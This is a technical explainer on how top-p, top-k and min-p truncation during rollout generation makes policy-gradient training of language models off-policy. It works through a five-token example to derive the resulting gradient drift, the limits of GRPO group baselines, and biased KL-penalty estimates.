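# Nucleus sampling as a source of off-policy data in policy-gradient training of language models

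## What are nucleus sampling and policy-gradient training?

Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, generates text from a language model by drawing each word at random from only the most probable candidates. Policy-gradient training is a family of reinforcement learning methods in which a model writes text, a grader assigns that text a reward, and an update makes higher-reward text more probable. This training needs a constant supply of text from the model, and the software that produces it usually offers nucleus sampling as a setting. If the setting is on and the training calculation doesn't account for it, the text comes from a different distribution than the one used in the calculation.

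### From logits to a sampled token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step there is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything generated so far, and from the prefix the model computes one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

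$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution $\pi$. In reinforcement learning, a distribution over actions is called a policy. Here the action is choosing a token, so $\pi$ is the policy.

Exact sampling draws each token from $\pi$ without modifying the distribution. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that exact samples from GPT-2 Large, a model of 762 million parameters, became incoherent. Beam search, which looks for a continuation of high total probability, fell into loops instead, in one case repeating the name of a Mexican university. The paper attributed the incoherence to the "unreliable tail": tens of thousands of tokens that each have very little probability but together are drawn too often. A bad token also harms the text that follows, because it joins the prefix on which every later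 prediction depends.

Their remedy was nucleus sampling, which has four steps at each prefix:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Add up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches a chosen threshold $p$.
3. Discard every token below that point.
4. Divide the surviving probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to one, and draw from the result.

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, and $p$ is 0.9. The first two tokens total 0.80, which is less than $p$. The third brings the total to 0.92, so the procedure stops at three tokens.

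| Token | Policy π | Running total | Kept? | Sampler μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | 0.543 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | yes | 0.326 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.92 | yes | 0.130 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.97 | no | 0 |
| E | 0.03 | 1.00 | no | 0 |

Tokens A, B and C form the kept set $S$, which is also called the nucleus under top-p. The kept mass $\pi(S)$ is 0.92 and the discarded mass is 0.08. The last column shows the sampler $\mu$, the distribution from which the text is sampled. For a kept token, $\mu_v = \pi_v/\pi(S)$, and for all other tokens $\mu_v = 0$.

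Top-p is one of several truncation rules. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) writes them in a common form, in which each rule selects tokens by some criterion and renormalises over them. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, so $k = 2$ in the example would leave A at 0.625 and B at 0.375. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. A fraction of 0.2 sets the cut-off at 0.10, which again leaves A, B and C. Temperature instead divides all logits by a number $T$ before the softmax, so no token drops to zero. A $T$ below one shifts probability towards the likely tokens (at $T = 0.5$, A rises from 0.50 to about 0.70), and a $T$ above one evens the distribution out.

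Holtzman and colleagues preferred top-p to top-k because the number of reasonable next words varies so much. A small $k$ makes the text bland where hundreds of words would fit, while a large $k$ lets in unsuitable tokens where only one or two would, and renormalisation then raises their probability. A threshold on total probability adapts to both cases. On 5,000 generated passages, nucleus sampling came closest to human text in perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text, and scored best in an evaluation that combined human judgements with statistics. These results concern the quality of text for readers and come from a 2019 model. Li and colleagues point out that models that have gone through later stages of training tend to have much sharper distributions, so that only a few tokens survive truncation at a typical step.

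### REINFORCE and the score

Training with a reward starts from a simple aim, which is to raise the average reward $R(y)$ of the responses $y$ that the policy produces. The average is a sum over every possible response, $\sum_y \pi(y) R(y)$, and nobody can compute it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a class of methods under the name REINFORCE that follow its gradient using samples alone. The derivation, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives in full, takes two moves. Differentiating the sum with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ gives $\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(y)$. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one can replace $\nabla \pi(y)$ by $\pi(y) \nabla \log \pi(y)$, and the sum turns back into an average over the policy's own responses:

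$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big]$$

We can estimate this average by drawing responses from $\pi$, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and taking the mean. The subscript $y \sim \pi$ means that the responses have to come from the same distribution that appears inside the logarithm.

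The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient also splits into one term per token. The term for a sampled token $v$, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_v$, is called the token's score and gives the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. In the simplest case, where the parameters are the logits at one prefix, the score has one entry per logit, equal to $1 - \pi_v$ for the sampled token and $-\pi_u$ for every other token $u$. If B is sampled in the five-token example, its score is −0.50 for A, +0.70 for B, −0.12 for C, −0.05 for D and −0.03 for E. A positive reward therefore raises the logit of B and lowers the logits of all the tokens that were not sampled.

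### Why a constant reward should teach nothing

That last effect looks alarming, because a reward of one for every response would still push up whatever token happened to come out. Over many draws the pushes cancel. Averaging the score over tokens from $\pi$ gives

$$\sum_v \pi_v \nabla_\theta \log \pi_v = \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_v = \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_v = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The expected score is zero because probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are. For example, token B's logit goes up by 0.70 in the 30% of draws that select B and down by 0.30 in the other 70%. Both products are 0.21, so the changes average to zero. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) describes the same fact with a thought experiment in which the reward is always +1. The environment then provides no signal, and under exact sampling the expected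 update is zero at every prefix.

Practitioners rely on this identity all the time, because it lets them subtract a baseline from the reward. For a constant $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R\,\nabla \log \pi] - b \cdot 0$$

so the expected gradient stays the same for any $b$. The baseline may even depend on the prefix, so long as it does not depend on the token drawn there. What changes is the noise. With rewards of zero and one and no baseline, each correct response pushes its own tokens up and each wrong one does nothing, and an estimate from a handful of samples swings widely. Subtracting something close to the average reward makes below-average responses count against their tokens, and the estimate settles down. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, and it sets the sign and size of a response's update.

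This argument depends on the weights in the first sum being $\pi_v$. If we use the sampler's probabilities instead, the terms no longer add up to the gradient of 1, which is zero, so a constant that had no effect on average under exact sampling can change the policy.

### Group-based training

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for this kind of training, gets its baseline from a second large network that predicts the expected reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops that network. Instead, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and GRPO calculates the baseline from their rewards. The method suits tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known results. Training on such tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

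If three of eight responses to a problem are correct, and the reward is one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, the mean reward is 0.375. Subtracting it gives each correct response an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375, so the eight advantages add up to zero. If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The original GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Some later work omits this step; *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), for example, only subtracts the mean.

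The group mean baseline includes each response's own reward. Marek and Ryabinin note that for a group of $G$ responses, this multiplies the expected on-policy gradient by $1 - 1/G$, or 7/8 here, without changing its direction. Averaging only the other responses' rewards avoids this scaling.

Every token of a response receives the response's advantage, and the training objective adds up the token terms. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, write it as

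$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \sum_i \omega_i A_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, $s_{i,t}$ is the prefix before its $t$-th token and $\omega_i$ is the weight of each of its tokens. The choice of $\omega_i$ sounds like bookkeeping. Standard GRPO divides by the length of the response, so that long and short responses count equally. Many newer recipes give all tokens the same weight, and then a response of 2,000 tokens has four times the total weight of one with 500. Under this second convention the advantages still sum to zero over the responses of a group, but in general they do not sum to zero over its tokens.

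### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when they come from the policy that the update differentiates, and off-policy otherwise. The derivation of REINFORCE assumes on-policy data. Large training systems never quite meet this assumption, and Lambert describes two common reasons. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so a system may take several gradient steps on one batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. Some systems also generate and train at the same time to keep all their processors busy, so they train on text from a slightly older copy of the model.

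The textbook correction is importance sampling. An average under $\pi$ equals an average under another distribution $\mu$ if each sample has the right weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi}[f(v)] = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_v}{\mu_v} f(v)\right]$$

The fraction is the importance ratio. If the current policy gives a token probability 0.30 and the older policy gave it 0.25, the token is weighted by 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. The identity holds only if $\mu$ can produce every token that contributes to the average, as an older copy of the full softmax can.

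PPO puts such a ratio, between the current policy and the one that generated the batch, into its objective and limits its effect by clipping. With the usual clipping setting of 0.2, a token from a good response stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token from a bad response stops once its ratio falls below 0.8, because the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction. Otherwise, PPO takes an ordinary policy-gradient step. GRPO uses the same clipping. On the first step after generation, the ratio is one if both probabilities come from the same computation, so clipping has no effect.

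### Two engines for one model

In practice, two separate programs run the same model. An inference engine such as vLLM, built for fast generation, writes the rollouts, which are the responses used for training. A training framework, called the learner, then recomputes the log-probability of every token in the finished text and calculates the gradient. Even with identical weights, the two programs can produce slightly different log-probabilities because they round and add numbers in different orders. Marek and Ryabinin give an extreme example from four-bit arithmetic, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 comes to 3 and 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) comes to 2.

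Sampling settings are a more deliberate source of disagreement between the inference engine and the learner. The engine applies a temperature, a top-p threshold and a top-k limit before drawing each token. The learner, unless programmed otherwise, takes the softmax over the whole vocabulary. In the five-token example, the engine draws B with probability 0.326 while the learner differentiates the logarithm of 0.30, and this gap would remain even if their logits matched exactly. Wang and colleagues use the term "sampler mismatch" for any such difference between the distribution that generates the text and the one the learner differentiates.

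Some teams truncate deliberately, and DeepSeek-AI argues that top-p and top-k keep extremely improbable tokens from becoming optimisation targets. It also warns that truncation destabilises training unless the learner is changed to match. Other teams may truncate unintentionally. Wang and colleagues read the source code of 19 trainers in 18 reinforcement learning frameworks and found that most sample at temperature 1 without truncation by default. One exception, ROLL, defaulted to a temperature of 0.95, top-p of 0.7 and top-k of 50, but its learner applied none of the three. Megatron-LM's reinforcement learning code left top-k unset, and from their reading of the code, the serving software then uses the model's default, which is 20 for Qwen3.

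## How does truncation change the distribution of the training data?

Truncation slightly changes the distribution each token is sampled from. Over a long response these changes compound, until the sampler's distribution over complete responses barely overlaps with the policy's.

### The distance at one prefix

One way to measure the gap between the sampler μ and the policy π at a prefix is the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two distributions and halves the sum:

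$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu, \pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_v |\mu_v - \pi_v|$$

In the five-token example, A, B and C gain 0.0435, 0.0261 and 0.0104, a total of 0.08. D and E lose 0.05 and 0.03, also a total of 0.08. The absolute changes sum to 0.16, and half of that is 0.08, the discarded mass. Half the sum equals the discarded mass for any truncation, because the kept tokens gain exactly what the discarded tokens lose.

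The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. Every kept token has the same ratio, $\mu_v/\pi_v = 1/\pi(S)$, so the average under the sampler is simple:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{v \in S} \mu_v \log \frac{\mu_v}{\pi_v} = -\log \pi(S)$$

In the example, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ is −log 0.92, or about 0.083 nats. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$ is infinite because the policy assigns some probability to D and E, while the sampler assigns them none.

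At any one prefix, top-p discards at most $1-p$ of the probability, so with $p = 0.95$ the total variation distance between the full and truncated distributions is at most 0.05. Top-k and min-p have no such limit. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, top-k with $k = 20$ discards 98% of the probability. If one token has probability 0.1 and a hundred others have 0.009 each, min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps only the top token and discards 90%.

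Truncation preserves the relative odds of the kept tokens, so A is 1.67 times as likely as B both before and after. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that under top-k, a sampled token's full-softmax probability in the learner divided by its truncated probability in the engine equals the kept mass. The same is true of the other truncation rules. A team can therefore calculate the discarded mass at every position from its logs, if the engine records probabilities after truncation and the learner and the engine otherwise agree.

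### The distance over a response

A response survives truncation only if each of its tokens lies in the kept set at its own prefix. Writing $S_t$ for the kept set at step $t$, the sampler's probability of a surviving response is

$$\mu(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\prod_t \pi(S_t)}$$

and every other response has probability zero. All surviving responses become more likely and all others vanish. The total variation distance between the two distributions over complete responses is therefore the probability that an exact sample leaves the kept set at least once.

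Suppose the kept mass is 0.99 at every prefix. A 100-token response sampled without truncation then stays inside every nucleus with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. For 1,000 tokens the probability is about 4 in 100,000, and the total variation distance between the truncated and untruncated distributions is 0.99996. A kept mass of 0.99 is realistic. Wang and colleagues report it as the mean in runs that sampled up to 2,048 tokens from a 2-billion-parameter model, using top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. In practice the kept mass varies along a response, which makes the product smaller than if every value equaled the mean.

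The KL divergence grows in proportion to the length of the response. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the chain rule to express the divergence over a response as the sum of the token-level divergences, averaged over the prefixes that the sampler reaches. At 0.01005 nats per token, 1,000 tokens give about 10 nats. The same paper tracks how the prefixes shift. Both distributions start from the same prompt, but in the example above the total variation distance between their prefixes is already 0.63 after 100 tokens, so the learner trains on continuations of text that is already a biased selection.

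A distance of almost one shows that the data are off-policy, but it doesn't predict how much the mismatch harms training, because small differences in wording can produce it. In this example, an exact sample of 1,000 tokens contains on average ten tokens that truncation would discard, and a single one is enough to make the response impossible under nucleus sampling. That token counts the same whether it is an unusual synonym or an error that ruins the argument.

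Truncation also changes how often the surviving responses appear relative to one another. For example, two 100-token responses may be equally likely under the policy, but one has a kept mass of 0.999 at every step and the other 0.96. If both survive, the sampler produces the second about 54 times as often, because it divides that response's probability by a much smaller product of kept masses. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) summarises work by Kempton and Burrell (2025), who call this factor the local normalization distortion. They found that its variance across responses, not its mean, matters for the quality and diversity of text. That makes sense, since a factor common to all surviving responses would leave their relative frequencies unchanged.

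One could avoid the distortion by sampling from the full distribution and rejecting any response that contains a token outside the kept set. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) compares this global normalisation with the usual token-by-token normalisation, and bounds the divergence between them in terms of the smallest kept mass at any prefix. Rejection would be impractical for producing rollouts, because if only 4 in 100,000 responses of 1,000 tokens stay within the kept set, each usable response would take more than 20,000 attempts.

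### Why the threshold does not fix the mismatch

In an appendix to *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider truncated sampling from a reference model. They define $\tau_x$ as the total variation distance between the truncated and full distributions over complete responses to a prompt $x$. The token-level threshold $p$ limits the probability removed at each prefix, but $\tau_x$ also depends on the number of prefixes and on how confident the model is at each. They therefore note that the threshold doesn't set $\tau_x$ to $1-p$, and $p = 0.95$ doesn't mean that 95% of the data are sound. At this threshold, the distance is only 0.02 for a 20-token answer with a kept mass of 0.999 throughout, but nearly one for the 1,000-token response above.

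Their method shows what this does to an average. For every prompt it needs the mean of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses from a frozen reference model, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is a constant, 0.2 by default. The main experiments on Qwen3-1.7B estimate this mean from 24 responses per prompt. The error in its logarithm has two parts:

- Sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of responses grows.
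- Decoding bias, the difference between the log of the mean under truncated sampling and the log of the mean under exact sampling. More responses don't reduce it.

Suppose that rewards are zero or one, and that exact samples are correct 20% of the time and truncated samples 25%. The two means are then about 30.5 and 37.9, so the log of the estimate converges to a value 0.22 too high, and drawing more responses does not remove this error. The appendix uses $\tau_x$ to bound the worst-case bias. With this $\beta$ and rewards between zero and one, the bound is 2.1 at a distance of 0.05 and 5 at a distance of one. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the bias in training, because they drew the reference responses at temperature one without truncation.

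### Tokens that never appear

Under-sampling a token slows learning about it, but if the token has zero probability, the model can't learn about it from samples at all. Suppose that in the five-token example D begins the only correct solution. Exact sampling picks D in 5% of draws, so a group of eight responses includes it at least once about 34% of the time. The truncated sampler never picks D, so its data would be the same if D led to a wrong answer. Collecting more of this data or reweighting it therefore can't show whether D leads to a correct answer.

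The sampler lacks full support, meaning that it assigns zero probability to some tokens that the policy can produce. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, need full support for their analysis of training on stale rollouts, so they disabled nucleus truncation in their experiments. They show that with full support, the total variation distance at a prefix equals half the average of $|\pi_v/\mu_v - 1|$ over sampled tokens, so we can estimate it from the data. In the five-token example, every sampled token has a ratio of 0.92, so the formula gives 0.04, but the true distance is 0.08. The formula misses the half that comes from D and E because they are never sampled.

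Some training methods can provide feedback on discarded tokens without sampling them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. The student generated text with top-p 0.99, but the loss compared the two models over the whole vocabulary at every prefix in that text. This works because the teacher supplies a probability for every token. A program that checks mathematics answers supplies one reward for each finished response, so it provides no feedback on a token that no response contains. Even the full-vocabulary comparison covers only prefixes in the student's text, so it excludes the text that would have followed a discarded token.

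An excluded token can enter the nucleus later if training on other text raises its probability, because the engine recomputes the kept set from the current model at every prefix. But while the token is excluded, it is never sampled, so it can't earn rewards that would raise its probability. It is also hard to say in general what the missing responses have in common. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) lists this among its limitations and raises the possibility that truncation excludes particular types or sources of language without anyone noticing.

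### Why the mismatch varies by prefix

The size of a top-p nucleus adapts to the shape of the distribution. The discarded mass varies less regularly, because the procedure stops at the first token that brings the running total to at least $p$, and the total may overshoot $p$ by a little or a lot. With $p = 0.95$, the discarded mass is 0.04 if the top token has probability 0.96, but only 0.001 if it has probability 0.999.

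In both of these cases only one token survives, so the engine always writes the top token. All responses in a group that reach this prefix continue with the same token, so the group offers no comparison between alternatives there. The desmoothing paper criticizes top-p for this, having found that it truncates peaked distributions too heavily. The discarded 4% of the probability may well include several reasonable continuations.

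Deterministic positions are common, but their number is a poor guide to the size of the mismatch. In rollouts from the 9-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues studied, again with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, the top token alone exceeded the threshold at 60% of positions. Those positions accounted for only 12% of the total sharpness gap, which determines the first-order effect of the mismatch on entropy. The remaining positions contributed about eleven times as much each, on average. In a separate calculation on an artificial vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the gap at a one-token nucleus fell from 0.015 to 0.002 as the top token's probability rose from 0.957 to 0.985. Truncation presumably does little harm at most deterministic positions, because the policy would almost always have chosen the same token anyway.

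### How truncation differs from other sources of mismatch

Truncation is one of several reasons why the sampler and the learner's distribution differ. The others leave every token reachable.

| Source | Distribution that produces the text | Full support? | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Policy restricted to the kept set | No | Turn off top-p, top-k and min-p |
| Unapplied temperature | Policy with its logits divided by $T$ | Yes | Sample at $T = 1$, or divide the learner's logits by $T$ |
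| Stale weights | Full softmax of an older copy | Yes | Finish each update before generating again |
| Numerical differences | Full softmax of slightly different logits | Yes, in exact arithmetic | Run identical computations in both programs |

A sampling distribution with full support can still differ greatly from the policy. Sampling the five-token example at $T = 0.5$ gives a total variation distance of 0.20, more than twice that of truncation. The probability of token E falls by a factor of twelve, from 0.03 to 0.0025, but its reward can still be observed in a large enough sample, and an importance ratio can in principle restore its weight.

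Staleness is harder to summarise with one number. Marek and Ryabinin note that different parts of a single rollout can come from different versions of the model, especially in agentic coding, where some episodes take minutes and others take days. Yang and colleagues split the logarithm of a token's importance ratio into a part due to weight updates and a part due to the software. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, sending new weights to the engine either every step or every eight steps. The average size of the log-ratio stayed in a narrow band with the shorter delay but spiked above 0.03 with the longer one. Truncation with a kept mass of 0.99 gives a log-ratio of 0.01 at each sampled token. It also makes every token it keeps too frequent, whereas an older copy of the model makes some tokens too frequent and others too rare.

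Numerical differences arise partly because the engine generates one token at a time, while the learner processes the whole response in parallel. According to Marek and Ryabinin, switching both programs from the bf16 number format to fp16 greatly reduces the differences but does not eliminate them. Mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks, are more susceptible to these differences. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that a tiny difference can change which sub-networks are chosen and make a token's probability jump.

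These sources can also affect which tokens truncation removes. If the weights are stale, the kept set comes from the older model and may exclude a token to which the current policy gives a high probability. Rounding can also move a token into or out of the set. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the kept set from the learner's logits in the 2B runs, about 0.06% of the sampled tokens fell outside it, or about one token on average in a response at the 2,048-token limit.

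## What bias enters the gradient when nothing is corrected?

When the engine truncates and the learner doesn't correct for it, the learner computes each token's score from the full policy π, but how often each score appears depends on the sampler μ. The average update then contains a term, called drift, that depends on how well the responses did overall rather than on which tokens helped.

### Drift and signal

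Take one prefix. The sampler draws a token $v$, the rest of the response follows, and the finished response receives an advantage $A$. Averaged over many such draws, this position contributes $\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\,\nabla\log\pi_v]$ to the update. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and Marek and Ryabinin use this identity to split the update in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\,\nabla\log\pi_v] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[A]\;\bar g}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(A,\nabla\log\pi_v)}_{\text{signal}}, \qquad \bar g = \sum_v \mu_v\,\nabla\log\pi_v$$

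Here $\bar g$ is the expected score under the sampler. The signal favours tokens that tend to appear in the better responses from this prefix. The drift depends on the advantages only through their mean, so shuffling the advantages among the tokens would not change it. Under exact sampling $\bar g$ is zero, so the drift disappears whatever the mean advantage is.

For truncation, $\bar g$ has a simple form. Every kept token has $\mu_v = \pi_v/\pi(S)$, and $\pi_v\nabla\log\pi_v = \nabla\pi_v$, so

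$$\bar g = \frac{1}{\pi(S)}\sum_{v\in S}\nabla\pi_v = \frac{\nabla\pi(S)}{\pi(S)} = \nabla\log\pi(S)$$

Wang and colleagues derive this in an appendix. The drift is thus the mean advantage times the direction that increases the kept mass. It moves probability into the kept set if responses from this prefix have a positive mean advantage, and out of it if the mean is negative.

The same vector is also the negative gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ with $\mu$ held fixed, because $\pi$ enters that divergence only through $-\sum_v\mu_v\log\pi_v$. This sum is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. The drift therefore trains the policy to imitate its own truncated copy after a promising prefix, and pushes it away from that copy after a prefix that already contains a mistake.

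### The update in logits

In the five-token example, suppose that every response has an advantage of 1. Averaging the logit scores over the sampler's draws then gives an expected update of $\mu-\pi$:

| Token | Exact sampling | Truncated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.043 |
| B | 0 | +0.026 |
| C | 0 | +0.010 |
| D | 0 | −0.050 |
| E | 0 | −0.030 |

The imbalance can be seen in token D's logit, which falls by 0.05 each time the sampler draws another token. Under exact sampling, 5% of draws produce D, and each raises its logit by 0.95, which on average exactly offsets the decreases. Truncation removes those draws, so D's logit only falls.

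Top-p limits the drift because it caps the discarded mass, as Wang and colleagues point out. At $p=0.95$, the absolute changes in a prefix's logits sum to at most 0.10 times the product of the step size and the magnitude of the mean advantage. Even a small drift matters over many updates because, unlike sampling noise, it doesn't average out as the number of samples grows.

Now let A earn a reward of 1 and every other token earn 0. We compare the true gradient of the full policy's average reward with the gradient of the average reward under the renormalised distribution μ. The last two columns give the uncorrected update with two different baselines.

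| Token | True gradient | Renormalised distribution | Uncorrected, baseline 0 | Uncorrected, baseline 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.250 | +0.248 | +0.272 | +0.237 |
| B | −0.150 | −0.177 | −0.163 | −0.184 |
| C | −0.060 | −0.071 | −0.065 | −0.074 |
| D | −0.025 | 0 | −0.027 | +0.013 |
| E | −0.015 | 0 | −0.016 | +0.008 |

The renormalised column equals the signal. The drift is the difference between that column and each uncorrected column, with a mean advantage of 0.543 for a baseline of 0 and −0.257 for a baseline of 0.8. Changing the baseline changes the uncorrected update but not the true gradient. With the higher baseline, the uncorrected update raises D and E, which have zero reward and were never sampled.

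With a baseline of 0, the uncorrected update is the true gradient divided by 0.92, so only its size is wrong. For any single prefix, apart from such a scale factor, the uncorrected update is what the true gradient would be if every discarded token had an advantage of zero. D and E earn zero reward, so this assumption is correct when the baseline is 0. With a baseline of 0.8, their advantages should be −0.8, and treating them as zero makes D and E look better than B and C. If D earned the reward instead of A, the uncorrected update with no baseline would be zero everywhere, because no sampled response would earn anything.

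### Why subtracting the group mean is not enough

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which makes the mean advantage zero and removes the drift when each response is a single token. All responses then share the same prefix, and the expected update becomes the renormalised column, apart from the usual factor of $1-1/G$. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the cancellation holds in every group, not only on average. The centred rewards sum to zero, so any vector that is the same for all responses drops out when we multiply it by each centred reward and add the results.

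Longer responses pass through different prefixes, and the advantages sum to zero over the whole group but not at each prefix. Suppose the first token is X or Y with equal probability, X always leads to a correct answer, and Y never does. The second token comes from the five-token distribution in both cases and does not affect the reward. In a large group the mean reward is 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 after X and −0.5 after Y.

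| Second token | Drift after X | Drift after Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.022 | −0.022 |
| B | +0.013 | −0.013 |
| C | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| D | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| E | −0.015 | +0.015 |

Both columns would be zero under exact sampling, as they should be for a token that makes no difference. A network shares its parameters between prefixes, so the two pushes may partly offset each other, but they are not guaranteed to cancel.

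Han and Hu derive the remainder for a general family of token weights, of which the uncorrected update is the case where every weight is one. It is the covariance, across responses, between the reward and the sum of the expected scores at all the prefixes a response visits:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\Big(R,\ \sum_t \bar g_t\Big)$$

This is zero if the sum is the same for every response. In practice, correct and incorrect responses visit different prefixes and have different lengths, and both differences affect the sum.

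The same paper finds that centring the scores adds nothing to group centring when each response is treated as a single action. This is consistent with the result above. Group centring removes the effect of a reward shared by all responses, but a token with no influence on the reward has an expected update of zero only if the expected score is zero at each prefix.

Marek and Ryabinin note that a baseline equal to the expected reward at every prefix would remove the drift in expectation. PPO's value network would provide such a baseline if its predictions were perfect, but GRPO uses only one baseline for the whole response.

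The same authors have some evidence that group centring reduces the problem. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a small artificial disturbance to the sampler's weights. Among the three reward schemes they tried online, training was least stable with uncentred rewards of one and zero, and most stable with group-centred rewards. The mismatch here came from altered weights, not truncation, but the decomposition into drift and signal is the same for both.

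### Two possible targets

So far the "true" gradient has been the gradient of $J_\pi$, the full policy's average reward. One could instead improve $J_\mu$, the average reward of the text that the truncated sampler produces. *Sampler Replay* (2026) observes that existing work on mismatch treats the learner's distribution as the policy to improve, and proposes training the sampler instead. It discusses rounding, quantisation and stale weights, but the distinction applies equally to truncation. A team that will serve its model with the same top-p setting has reason to improve $J_\mu$, while one that will sample from the full distribution should improve $J_\pi$.

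The gradients of $J_\pi$ and $J_\mu$ can disagree. If only D earns a reward, the gradient of $J_\pi$ raises D's logit by 0.0475, but the gradient of $J_\mu$ is zero because a small increase in D's logit doesn't bring D into the kept set.

The gradient of $J_\mu$ uses the score of the sampler's own probabilities. Since $\log\mu_v = \log\pi_v - \log\pi(S)$ for a kept token, over a whole response it is

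$$\nabla J_\mu = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[A\sum_t\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_t) - \nabla\log\pi(S_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_t$ is the token drawn at step $t$ and $S_t$ is the kept set there. The uncorrected update leaves out the second term. Wang and colleagues note that a learner which renormalises over the kept set includes it and is then unbiased for the truncated policy. The formula does treat the kept sets as fixed. In the example, if the combined probability of A and B rose to 0.9, C would drop out of the nucleus at once, and a gradient can't account for such a jump.

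The uncorrected update also differs from $\nabla J_\pi$, because it omits the discarded responses and gives the remaining ones the wrong relative weights. For one-token responses, truncation raises the probability of every remaining response by the same factor, which is why one column of the table is proportional to the true gradient. For multi-token responses, the factor varies from one response to another, so no rescaling of the update recovers the true gradient.

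In general the uncorrected update isn't the gradient of any other objective either. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, mention that an off-policy update direction need not be the gradient of a function, and the five-token example shows this. If an update is the gradient of a smooth function, the rate at which A's update changes with B's logit must equal the rate at which B's update changes with A's logit. With a reward for A only and no baseline, these rates are −0.0071 and +0.0071. For any one batch, with the sampler fixed, the learner does climb a well-defined function, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\log\pi]$. But the next batch comes from a different sampler and has a different function, so no single quantity improves throughout training.

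### Sampled penalties for leaving a reference model

Many recipes subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to a reference model, usually the model before this training. The penalty is a constant β times $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the usual way to estimate the divergence is to average $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over sampled text. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) states that this estimate is unbiased provided the samples come from π, the first distribution in the divergence. Even then, individual estimates can be negative, although the true divergence never is.

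With truncated samples, the average itself can be negative. At one prefix it converges to

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\log\frac{\pi_v}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},v}}\Big] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

Suppose the reference model gives the five tokens probabilities of 0.54, 0.32, 0.12, 0.01 and 0.01. The true divergence is 0.056 nats, but the truncated estimate averages −0.063. The policy has moved probability from A and B to D and E, but the sampler never draws D or E, so the estimate includes only the fall in A and B.

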